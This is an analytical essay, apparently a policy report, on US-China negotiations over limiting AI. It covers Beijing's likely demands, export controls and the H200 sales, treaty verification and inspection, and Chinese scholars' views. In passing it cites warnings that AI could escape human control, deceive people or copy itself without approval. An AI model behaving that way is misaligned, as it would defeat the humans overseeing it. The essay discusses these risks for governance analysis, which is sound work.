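In an essay for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies described what each side wanted before Trump's visit in May 2026. Trump wanted the "three Bs" (beef, Boeing and beans), along with rare earths and help against fentanyl. Beijing wanted the "Three Ts" (trade, technology and Taiwan). Su thought China might give Trump most of what he wanted, but Washington was unlikely to meet China's main requests. Neither list includes a limit on AI. Asking for one would add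 a large American demand to an exchange that already looks unbalanced from Beijing.

### Relief from export controls

Relief from export controls is the only demand that Beijing has reportedly made a condition of talking about AI safety. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) cites people familiar with the 2024 Geneva talks, who said the Chinese delegates refused to discuss safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. These sources are anonymous, and China's own account mentions only a protest. Su treats the controls as part of the wider relationship, alongside tariffs and access to the American market.

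Washington could offer relief by letting Chinese companies buy finished chips, rent more computing power abroad, or buy the machines that make chips. Finished chips would help China soonest. The machines would probably be the biggest concession, because China could go on making chips with them for years after relations worsened. But in April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment and tighten them.

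Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely. He told 80,000 Hours that he would either repeal them or enforce them properly, because with smuggling, even Beijing might not know where China's chips are.

### The H200 chips that China hardly bought

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell some high-end AI chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The main chip was Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory. Beijing was unenthusiastic from the start. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from a hawkish Washington think tank, noted reports that China would limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes.

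Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes what followed. American rules issued in January required the chips to pass through the United States for testing. By the May summit, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each. If each had bought its full allowance, China would have gained about 750,000 chips, equal to roughly a third of the AI computing capacity it reported in June. But by late May Nvidia had delivered none under these approvals, and American officials have described H200 sales to China as minimal.

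As he left Beijing, Trump first said that the issue had not come up, that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to", and that it wanted to develop its own chips. He then said it had come up and that "something could happen on that". Fudan University objects that he blamed Chinese buyers for the effects of American conditions. The required testing in the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and paying the required charge could look like accepting Washington's authority over China's supply chain.

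Both explanations are probably true, but the timing favours Trump's. Reports that Beijing would limit purchases appeared before Washington issued the January rules, although the 25% charge was already public. Beijing also had an industry to protect, as Chinese AI chips made up more than 41% of shipments in China in 2025. Analysts had told the South China Morning Post's Luna Sun in July 2025 that American policy left China little choice but to push harder for self-reliance.

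The episode lowers the value of chip relief, at least in the form Washington offered. Beijing turned down a large amount of computing power that its companies could have used, so it is unlikely to accept intrusive limits on AI in return for a similar licence. Amanda Hsiao of Eurasia Group, writing for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, says that Beijing worried about creating new security vulnerabilities and that it expects Washington to return to competitive measures eventually. An offer that Washington could not easily reverse would be worth more to Beijing, and so would chipmaking machines, which would help China build the industry it is trying to protect.

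Chip relief still has some value, because Chinese developers may want it even if Chinese planners do not. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that China's AI companies, particularly start-ups, are short of compute, partly because of the controls and partly because they lack capital. Relief would fix only the first problem, but it could still lead some in Chinese industry to support a deal.

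Washington has also weakened its bargaining position. Trump asked for a share of the revenue, rather than limits on AI, in return for allowing H200 sales to China. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably expect to get the next chip on similar terms.

### Parity and American research

Beijing has not formally asked Washington for a right to reach parity in AI, but there are good reasons to expect that it would. Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have also made officials wary of being locked into second-tier status. ChinaTalk reports that Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the AI Plus plan, said the drafters agreed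 that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". An official who believes that will see a cap that keeps China behind as dangerous.

Unlike most of Beijing's requests, this one would be about the AI limits themselves. Granting it would mean giving up the lead that Washington believes makes negotiation possible. According to Fudan University, Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and called keeping that lead "of utmost importance".

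Washington could make the first concession by limiting its own companies, much as China asks the countries with the most warheads to cut first. Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should perhaps have started with American regulation. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that a rule might require American AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guessed that this would slow American progress by 25% to 50% but let China catch up only a little, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. He was thinking aloud, and the guess could be badly wrong. But a domestic rule would let Washington see whether Beijing responded before making any permanent concession.

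Plan A mainly offers China access to American algorithms, which Beijing does not seem to have asked for. Chinese developers already have some of this access. Before the May summit, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, and Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all the American AI companies. Beijing would concede less for secrets it can partly steal, although published research would be more complete than what it could steal.

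Plan A's research transparency would apply to Chinese developers too, and some people in China already suspect that requests to share safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets. In return, China would get American training methods but not the models, because the plan does not call for publishing weights. Washington could not take back published methods the way it can revoke a chip licence, so publishing them should be worth more to Beijing than a licence and be harder for Washington to agree to.

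### Developing countries and a forum for them

China began pushing for an AI body at the United Nations soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. According to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, under China's plan the West would share AI technology with poor countries, and Chinese diplomats have also floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. Together, these come close to an offer to limit AI in exchange for shared technology. But the technology would go to developing countries, and the article gives no terms for the pause.

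In July 2025, three days after Washington published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation for global cooperation on AI, according to ZNetwork's *The AI Race and the Space Race*. China calls it the World AI Cooperation Organization and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Xi promoted it at that autumn's APEC summit and again in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. Li's governance plan, announced at the conference where he proposed the organisation, also called for global technical standards, according to The Wire China. Just Security, an American law and policy site, sees the plan as part of China's effort to present itself as the champion of multilateralism, in opposition to American export controls.

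Beijing has therefore tied both demands mainly to its standing in the world. They would help China win friends among developing countries even if nobody limited AI. Washington could meet them without giving up much computing power, but Trump has rejected "globalist" regulation outright. His officials prefer to deal with China directly because the two countries hold about 90% of the world's frontier computing power. According to Fudan University, Bessent also has a rival ambition to put American practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

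Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Plan A would give other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". He calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. Beijing could hardly defend this arrangement to the countries it claims to speak for.

China would not lead the plan's governing body, the Consortium, either. Kokotajlo wants it to include every country with a significant part of the chip supply chain, and most of those are American allies or partners. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan expects China to object to any body in which democracies could outvote it.

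### Limits on American military AI

Beijing has supported general rules on military AI, but it has not publicly offered to limit Chinese AI development in return for restraint by the Pentagon. The principle of human control over nuclear weapons applies equally to both countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, another contributor to the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's collection, would extend it to the other nuclear powers. That extension would require Washington to give up very little.

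A promise not to use advanced models against Chinese infrastructure would matter more to Beijing, given the security minister's warnings about Mythos. Washington would also have to give up much more, because the promise would restrict American cyber operations that nobody outside the government can easily observe. Bessent avoided this subject in May by describing the proposed AI protocol as a way to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", which would let both governments keep using AI against each other.

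Concern for its own military would limit how far Beijing pressed the demand, since any rule strict enough to hold back the US military would probably bind the PLA too. Plan A restrains military AI indirectly, by placing nearly all AI chips in data centres that the other side can audit. Friedman lists constraints on military development among the reasons Chinese leaders might refuse.

### Taiwan

Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing island that buys American weapons, and wants Washington to limit those sales. Hsiao adds that Beijing hopes Trump will change how the United States describes its Taiwan policy. She doubts that Beijing would offer much in return, because it does not expect a change to last. These requests concern the wider relationship, but Beijing has linked Taiwan to unrelated subjects before. In 2022 it broke off climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House,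 visited the island, and it could suspend an AI agreement for a similar reason.

Washington has already made some concessions without asking for limits on AI in return. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that Trump blocked a stopover by Taiwan's president, halted arms sales to the island and let Nvidia sell some chips to China, while Beijing kept imposing sanctions on American companies. If Beijing expects more such concessions anyway, it has little reason to accept limits on AI to get them.

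A larger concession on Taiwan could be the most damaging item on the list. If an agreement made Taiwan easier to coerce, Beijing could gain influence over the chips that American AI depends on and upset the balance of compute that the agreement had set.

Plan A offers China nothing on Taiwan, although it depends on the island's chip factories. Alexander writes that every relevant chip company and factory is in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests and would bargain for security guarantees and access to technology. Beijing might also refuse to let Taiwan sign an agreement as if it were a state. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo gave a conflict over Taiwan as an example of how the deal could collapse.

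### Plan A's price and Friedman's objection

*AI 2027* does not say what Beijing would want in exchange for a treaty. Plan A is much more specific, but its terms only partly match China's requests. For instance, it does not lift export controls. Alexander describes the plan's control of the chip supply as a tighter version of the present restrictions, with both countries taking part in the audits. China would help decide who gets chips, but it could not buy them freely.

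Some of the plan's terms also conflict with Beijing's reasons for refusing the H200. Kokotajlo suggests designing new chips so that they stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Each country's chips would depend on the other country, but Beijing would still be openly accepting the kind of vulnerability it feared in the H200. He also suggests that China build its new data centres in a country such as Canada, an American ally.

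Friedman's main criticism is that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain that both governments would accept. He writes that China would be attracted by "precisely the concessions most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington", and that Beijing would refuse a deal that kept a decisive American lead. He doubts that any terms exist that both sides would prefer to no deal.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo discussed the same problem as Friedman, though not in reply to him. He agreed that sharing algorithms is "a serious concession to China" and said this is partly why China might accept. In return, the United States would lock in an advantage in compute. He had no strong opinion on the exact terms and thought "horse trading" could produce a version both sides could accept.

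By Forethought's figures, the advantage he describes would leave the United States with less than twice China's compute, down from ten times as much now. Trading concessions also cannot solve Friedman's problem unless the two sides value them differently, so that one gains more than the other loses. A larger role for the United Nations might please Beijing more than it hurt American security, while the H200 episode suggests that some chip sales are worth less to Beijing than Congress supposes.

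Kokotajlo's better answer is that Americans have their own reasons to want a slowdown. Their AI could escape their control, a president or company chief could use it to become a dictator, and frightened rivals could start a war. If Washington takes these dangers seriously, it is protecting itself as well as making concessions to China.

The invented figures used to work out when Beijing would accept parity can be applied to Washington too, if it values parity the same way. When China has only a 20% chance of overtaking, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to Washington. The example gives a deal between such unequal rivals a 40% chance of breaking, so parity is worth only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and Washington refuses. It would accept only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 47.5%, the point at which racing is also worth 0.42. When China has a 60% chance of overtaking, the deal has only a 20% chance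 of breaking. Parity is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and racing is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to Washington, so Washington accepts. Beijing, for which racing is worth 0.54, barely accepts too. On these numbers, Friedman is wrong about a close race but right about a large American lead, which is what Washington has when it makes its offer in Plan A.

Even a president who agreed to the concessions in Plan A might be unable to deliver them. Friedman points out that private companies own America's data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Jake Werner of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, wrote for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy that the Chinese specialists he met in Beijing and Shanghai did not trust Trump to keep his deals and feared that American politics could wreck even a sound agreement. Beijing would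 therefore probably want American concessions early, in a form that the next president could not withdraw.

This also complicates Friedman's own proposal, which favors a gradual approach with narrow obligations and reversible concessions, including conditional relief from export controls. A government that wants lasting concessions will not offer much for reversible ones, and Fudan University judges that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair market access. China might accept conditions that bind both countries more readily than a 25% charge that only the United States collects. But it would probably concede little in return for small American concessions.

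| Demand | Evidence that Beijing wants it | Cost to Washington | Presence in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from export controls | Repeated requests, mostly about the wider relationship; reportedly a condition for safety talks in 2024; few H200 purchases | A smaller lead in compute; most serious for chipmaking machines | Plan A replaces the controls with joint control of the chip supply |
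| A right to reach parity | Indirect: wariness of unequal treaties and of falling into second place; would apply to the AI limits themselves | The American lead | Central to Plan A; the 2025 draft treaty comes close through its low ceiling |
| Access to algorithms or models | No clear request; companies already copy American work | Company secrets, permanently | Plan A publishes research but keeps weights closed |
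| Help for developing countries | Frequent requests, tied to China's global standing | Little compute, but a rival to American influence | Plan A gives other countries data centres, access and a share of the wealth |
| A United Nations or Chinese-led forum | Proposals since 2022, including the World AI Cooperation Organization | Little compute, but it contradicts Trump's stated policy | Plan A has a Consortium; the draft treaty gives China a founding seat on its council |
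| Limits on American military AI | General principles; no public offer to trade them for limits on Chinese AI development | Low for nuclear decisions, high for cyber operations | Indirect in Plan A, through audits of data centres |
| Concessions on Taiwan | A core request in the wider relationship, not tied to AI | Potentially the highest, including the security of its chip supply | Not offered in any of them; in *AI 2027* Beijing considers a blockade or invasion |

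## Whether Beijing would trust verification and admit inspectors

Even if the two governments agreed on terms, Beijing would still have to decide whether it could tell if the Americans were keeping their promises, and whether to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres. These are separate questions, because a government could be confident that it would catch the other side cheating and still refuse to admit inspectors itself. American writers often treat them as one engineering problem, how to monitor chips.

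### What Plan A asks each side to open

Under Plan A, as Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors into the factories. They would then locate all existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, called whitesites, where the other side's auditors would check that monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it. The equipment is not ready, and Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing it, thinks it would take one or two years to develop.

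Plan A estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips, a rate that would favor the United States because it has more chips to hide. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. If the United States has 80% of them and China 8%, as Forethought's figures for the period before the deal suggest, they hold 160 million and 16 million. If each hid 1.5%, China would keep 240,000 and the United States 2.4 million. The American total would exceed all the AI computing capacity China reported in June 2026. Plan A's hypothetical Chinese secret project makes slow progress partly because it has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents. An American project could have nearly five times as many and would start with better algorithms. Inspectors would have to find 99.85% of American chips to limit the United States to the same 240,000.

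Finding 98.5% of China's chips would also be difficult. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. Sellers' customer records are least reliable for these chips. If all of them were still working in 2029, inspectors could reach Plan A's figure only by finding nearly two-thirds of them and every other chip in China. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen described smugglers who learned of a coming inspection and disguised other servers as the missing ones. American agencies began investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, in 2024, but Washington did not blacklist it until November 2026, according to headlines collected by the Council on Foreign Relations.

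Some of the compute that Chinese companies use is outside China, so inspectors would need access there too. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire 2026), McGuire reports a White House claim that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand.

Beijing could help by handing over a list of the chips, if it knows where they are, but listing smuggled chips would also disclose export-control violations. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that chips stay in authorised locations, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that a treaty's chip register would serve the same purpose. They would probably want a promise that Washington would not use the register to prosecute suppliers or seize chips.

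The AI Futures Project gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A reader objected on the project's blog that Beijing could gain by signing and cheating, since the deal would slow the Americans down whether or not the secret project succeeded. This is a good objection, although if Beijing were caught, it would lose the shared research and might lose its data centres. The estimate is also tentative. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

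### Whether Beijing could believe the Americans

Beijing would have some advantages in checking on the United States. Information leaks from American AI companies, and their employees speak in public. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to support tools for controlling the pace of the most automated kinds of AI development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claim. These methods would probably work better in the United States than in China, where an engineer who reported a violation to foreigners could go to prison.

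Sales records are a bigger problem for Beijing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. To find America's existing chips, Beijing would therefore depend largely on sales records held by American companies and their partners. Chinese auditors in the factories could count new chips, but not those made before they arrived.

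Verification also shows only whether a country is complying now. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping the 2015 nuclear agreement, which China had also joined, but Washington still withdrew in May 2018. Chinese officials might trust the monitoring equipment and still expect the next American president to abandon an AI agreement.

Americans have the same doubt about China. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes Vice President Vance on the question. Asked in an interview whether the United States would pause if AI became too dangerous, he said "I don't know" and wondered whether China would pause too.

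### Why a weaker country keeps secrets

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the basic difficulty of verification. A country has to reveal information to prove that it is keeping an agreement, but that information can help its rival in an arms race or a war.

Inspections are more dangerous for the side with fewer weapons. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which is probably too low to risk a war. If inspections raised the chance for each missile to 99%, the chance of destroying all 20 would rise to 82%. A country with 400 missiles could be just as open and remain safe, because 0.99⁴⁰⁰ is about 2%. China had a small nuclear force for decades and relied on hiding it, so its officials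 have long regarded demands for transparency as a way for stronger countries to keep their advantage.

The argument applies only partly to AI. China would lose little by listing large data centres, which are already visible in satellite images, but it would lose more by listing smaller sites and showing auditors the power supplies, the cooling systems and the computers that do work for the army. Plan A relies on each government being able to destroy the other's computing power, so Beijing would find it hard to treat such knowledge as harmless. There is also a precedent for misusing inspections, since American officials admitted in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

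Inspection exposes China more to sabotage and the United States more to theft of trade secrets. Chinese inspectors inside OpenAI or Anthropic would see methods ahead of China's, while American inspectors inside DeepSeek would learn less that was new to them. Washington might therefore be the first to object to inspectors in the laboratories.

### China's record with inspectors

China has accepted more foreign inspection than its reputation suggests, though seldom where it had much to hide.

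| Arrangement | When China accepted it | What outsiders may check | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | In force 1989, with an added protocol in 2002 | Civilian nuclear sites chosen from a list that China draws up | All military sites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | Declared chemical plants and former weapons factories; in principle any site, at short notice | In practice, undeclared sites, since no country has ever demanded a short-notice inspection |
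| Border agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states | Signed 1997 | Troops and conventional weapons within 100 km of the border | Nuclear forces |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed 1996 | Tremors, sound and radioactive particles, from 11 stations in China | Test sites, until the treaty enters into force |
| American inspection of Chinese auditors | 2022 | Audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York | Other company records |
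| Nuclear arsenal | Never | Nothing | Numbers, locations and production |

The nuclear safeguards are weaker evidence of Beijing's willingness to admit inspectors than they look. IAEA inspectors visit a few Chinese civilian sites, including an enrichment plant in Shaanxi province built with Russian equipment. But the treaty system allows China to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors cannot catch it doing anything forbidden with its own military material. China also used to publish its civilian plutonium stocks voluntarily through the IAEA, but stopped after 2017.

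Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are the closest match for inspections of a commercial data centre. By China's own count, inspectors have made several hundred visits to Chinese sites since 1997. Many were to private factories with trade secrets, where inspectors had to establish that a legitimate business was not also making something banned. Managers could cover sensitive equipment if they satisfied the inspectors in another way. American factories are subject to the same inspections. China also had a separate reason to welcome the treaty, which obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China in 1945. The comparison is weakened because China had already decided to do without chemical weapons, whereas it has made no such decision about advanced AI.

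Beijing has admitted American inspectors in two areas, audits and exported technology, because its companies would have lost something valuable if it had refused. For more than a decade it refused to let American regulators see the work of auditors in China, citing state secrets. Then a law of December 2020 put about 200 Chinese companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges. Beijing agreed to give access in August 2022, and American inspectors spent several weeks that autumn reading the audit papers in Hong Kong. The US regulator announced that it had received complete access. In October 2022 Washington said it would restrict Chinese companies if Beijing delayed American checks on exported technology for more than two months, and China's commerce ministry began to allow more of them. Neither arrangement let outsiders see how China's most important technology worked.

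China's conduct in the test-ban talks is a bigger problem for the scenarios. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks until Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, searched it and found none, but Washington did not apologise. When diplomats later negotiated the test ban, China tried to stop countries from using spies' reports to justify an inspection. It also wanted a two-thirds vote before an inspection could start, but settled for 30 votes out of 51. An AI treaty would have to let inspectors visit suspicious undeclared sites, the kind of visit Beijing tried hardest to restrict. In July 2021 Beijing also rejected a World Health Organization plan to audit laboratories in Wuhan as part of the search for Covid-19's origins.

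A military data centre most resembles the nuclear arsenal, about which China reveals almost nothing. This may be starting to change. On 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risk, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Trump, Xi e Putin firmano una dichiarazione per ridurre il rischio nucleare* (2026). But a promise to reduce risk reveals far less than a published count of warheads would. The border agreement of 1997 is the best evidence that the Chinese army can tolerate foreign inspectors. But it set equal limits for both sides when neither expected to fight the other, and AI negotiators would have trouble reproducing either condition.

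### What Chinese officials and scientists have said about checking AI

China has made no well-known official proposal for verifying a limit on AI. Neither the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 nor the Action Plan of 2025 suggests that one country should inspect another's data centres.

At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers signed a statement with Western colleagues calling for research into ways to check safety claims made by AI developers, and potentially by other states. The statement did not call for inspectors, and the Chinese researchers did not speak for their government.

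The clearest official Chinese reaction to a verification technology was hostile. In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoors. Scher and Thiergart regard location-reporting chips as one of the less intrusive options, because they could reveal their general location without anyone entering the building. A Chinese official could see the same feature as a foreign tracking device inside a Chinese data centre. The objection might disappear if China helped design the device and chips used in America carried it too, but the lawmakers proposed it only for exports.

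China has not been consistent about verification in its positions on other weapons. Since 2008, China and Russia have proposed a treaty against weapons in space that includes no verification system, suggesting that one could be added later. On biological weapons, China supports negotiating a verification system and blames the United States for blocking one since 2001. American officials said then that inspections would endanger national security and confidential business information. Chinese officials could make much the same objection to inspections of AI.

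### McGuire's claim and two replies

McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, writes that any AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify". He adds that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, but gives no examples. He also doesn't explain the technical obstacle to verification, and he seems not to consider it permanent, since he expects Beijing to fear detection once American AI is far enough ahead.

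Other evidence supports part of his claim. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it structurally very difficult to check how buyers use chips inside China. Companies can move the chips after import or hide behind shell firms, and civilian and military users overlap. But the report describes checks that Washington imposes on an unwilling country, whereas a treaty would at least give inspectors a legal right to enter.

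The cruder of the two replies to McGuire is to send inspectors into the laboratories. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could read the messages, code and chip-use records of the other country's AI companies, question employees and walk through the data centres, but could not change anything. AI companies already keep detailed logs, so the system would need no new inventions. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argue that losing trade secrets would matter little because governments can steal them anyway. They point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

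This answer is convincing about declared laboratories but less so about Beijing's motives. Moscow admitted inspectors when its arsenal was about as large as America's. If China refused access or later withdrew it, Choussat and Khoja would have the United States slow Chinese AI through export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Inspectors who had read a company's code and studied its network would have learned a lot that could help with such attacks, and Beijing would have to admit them knowing this.

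The other reply relies on equipment that confirms a claim without revealing the work behind it. For example, a data centre could keep a record of what its chips did, and a computer that both sides trusted could rerun a sample of the jobs to check the record. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware and build at least one data centre that both sides had verified. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious. They think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but only with great political will, and most of the methods they examined need years of development. They also expect it to be difficult to build a computer that both Washington and Beijing trust.

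How well a treaty can be verified depends largely on what it limits. The 2025 draft treaty mainly caps the compute used in training, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran. Plan A's rising ceiling on capability would also require each side to test the other's models and make sure it was testing the right ones. McGuire says it is virtually impossible to tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights, and the tests themselves are still immature. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, developers of verification tools write that some tools can check only one kind of claim, so the developers need governments to say which claims matter most.

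McGuire is probably wrong that no AI agreement could be verified. Inspectors could probably check a high cap on training at large, declared sites, and China has accepted roughly comparable visits to its chemical plants. His claim is stronger for secret sites and military computers, where inspectors would need a kind of access China has never granted.

The verification methods that are ready now are the ones Beijing would find hardest to accept, because they put foreign inspectors inside its buildings. If a crisis pushed Washington and Beijing to negotiate next year, only those methods would be available. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to start preparing verification measures with China through the existing AI dialogue. Neither government has announced that it will do so.

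## What Chinese scholars and think tanks say about AI arms control

Chinese officials have published no terms for limiting AI, but Chinese scholars have argued for years about whether limits would help and whether Washington would offer them in good faith. Some scientists want joint limits because they fear a catastrophe. Many specialists in international relations prefer to build confidence in small steps. Some military and security analysts see arms control as a contest in which strong countries constrain weak ones. Several authors hold two of these views.

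### Scientists who fear a catastrophe

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has given the bluntest warnings. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. He thought finding one might take decades. MIRI's memo, which collects his remarks, adds that he signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter. The letter asked every AI laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

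The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all laboratories, including Chinese ones, to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese laboratory had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so the pause would have held back OpenAI while Chinese developers caught up. Chinese scientists who signed the letter were therefore not asking their own country to give up much.

Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner, warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". In March 2024 he had helped convene a meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University co-wrote with others and Science published in May 2024, called for governments to be ready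 to halt the development of models with worrying abilities. These proposals come closer to what the scenario writers want than anything Chinese officials have said. Xue's own remarks are milder. On the panel with Sanders, he complained that regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented, which fits Beijing's preference for the United Nations.

Not all scientists who share the fear conclude that AI should slow down. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers three of them, drawing mostly on speeches and articles in Chinese. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also signed the pause letter, and in 2025 he claimed, implausibly, that it was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. In the same interview he said that people should build stronger shields instead of dulling the spear. His academy has produced little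 research on such defenses. Huang has also consistently predicted that AI will match human abilities around 2045, which would put the danger well after the dates in *AI 2027* and Plan A.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, and has often said that safety is behind. A lab could close the gap by slowing its capability work or speeding up its safety work, and Zhou has chosen to fund more safety research. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of the field in China, believes that machines cannot become intelligent if they must obey people completely. He recommends testing and supervision at every stage of an AI system's life. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

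### Specialists who would start with small steps

In April 2025 Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, called on the two countries to rebuild trust so that they could "address the existential risks of AI", according to MIRI. She shares Zeng's concern but would start by repairing relations. Her centre has held unofficial talks on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and Sisson notes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that members of both delegations wrote it together. Such talks, which diplomats call Track II, can continue when governments stop speaking to each other, as happened on AI after the 2024 Geneva meeting.

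Three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre, Zhang Ao, Yu Yue and Li Ziyi, set out a similar approach after the summit of May 2026. They thought the political and technical conditions for comprehensive cooperation were still limited, which made regular communication more valuable. They expected the two governments to discuss chips in phases, one technical question at a time, with no sweeping relaxation of export controls. They also called chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in talks about AI. For them, building confidence involves the terms on which China can buy American technology, as well as the warnings and shared test results that American specialists usually mean by the phrase.

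In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, Lu and Cai (2025) of Tongji University in Shanghai see considerable room for cooperation on safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of AI weapons. They want the two countries to manage their competition in basic research, study risks together, complement each other in civilian uses, and concentrate on crisis management in military matters. None of this would require either government to cap training runs.

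Qi Haotian of Peking University explains why even small steps are difficult. In *超越二元论* (2025), Qi sorts relations between countries on AI into four kinds, according to how large a risk is and how easy it is to recognise: regulation and prevention, joint development, confrontational racing and cautious isolation. Qi argues that governments that judge the size of a risk differently will also differ in their willingness to cooperate and the precautions they take. Plan A assumes that Chinese leaders worry much as Americans do. On Qi's account, if they worried less, the Americans would push for stricter measures than China wanted, and each side would find the other unreasonable.

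Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to modelling AI agreements on nuclear ones in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They argue that grouping AI with nuclear weapons as a disruptive technology overlooks how differently the two work and cause harm, and that treating the United States and China as a new version of the United States and the Soviet Union leaves out every other country. They still want global cooperation on AI safety. Their objections are a problem for Plan A, which borrows the idea of mutual destruction from nuclear strategy and gives most of the world a marginal role.

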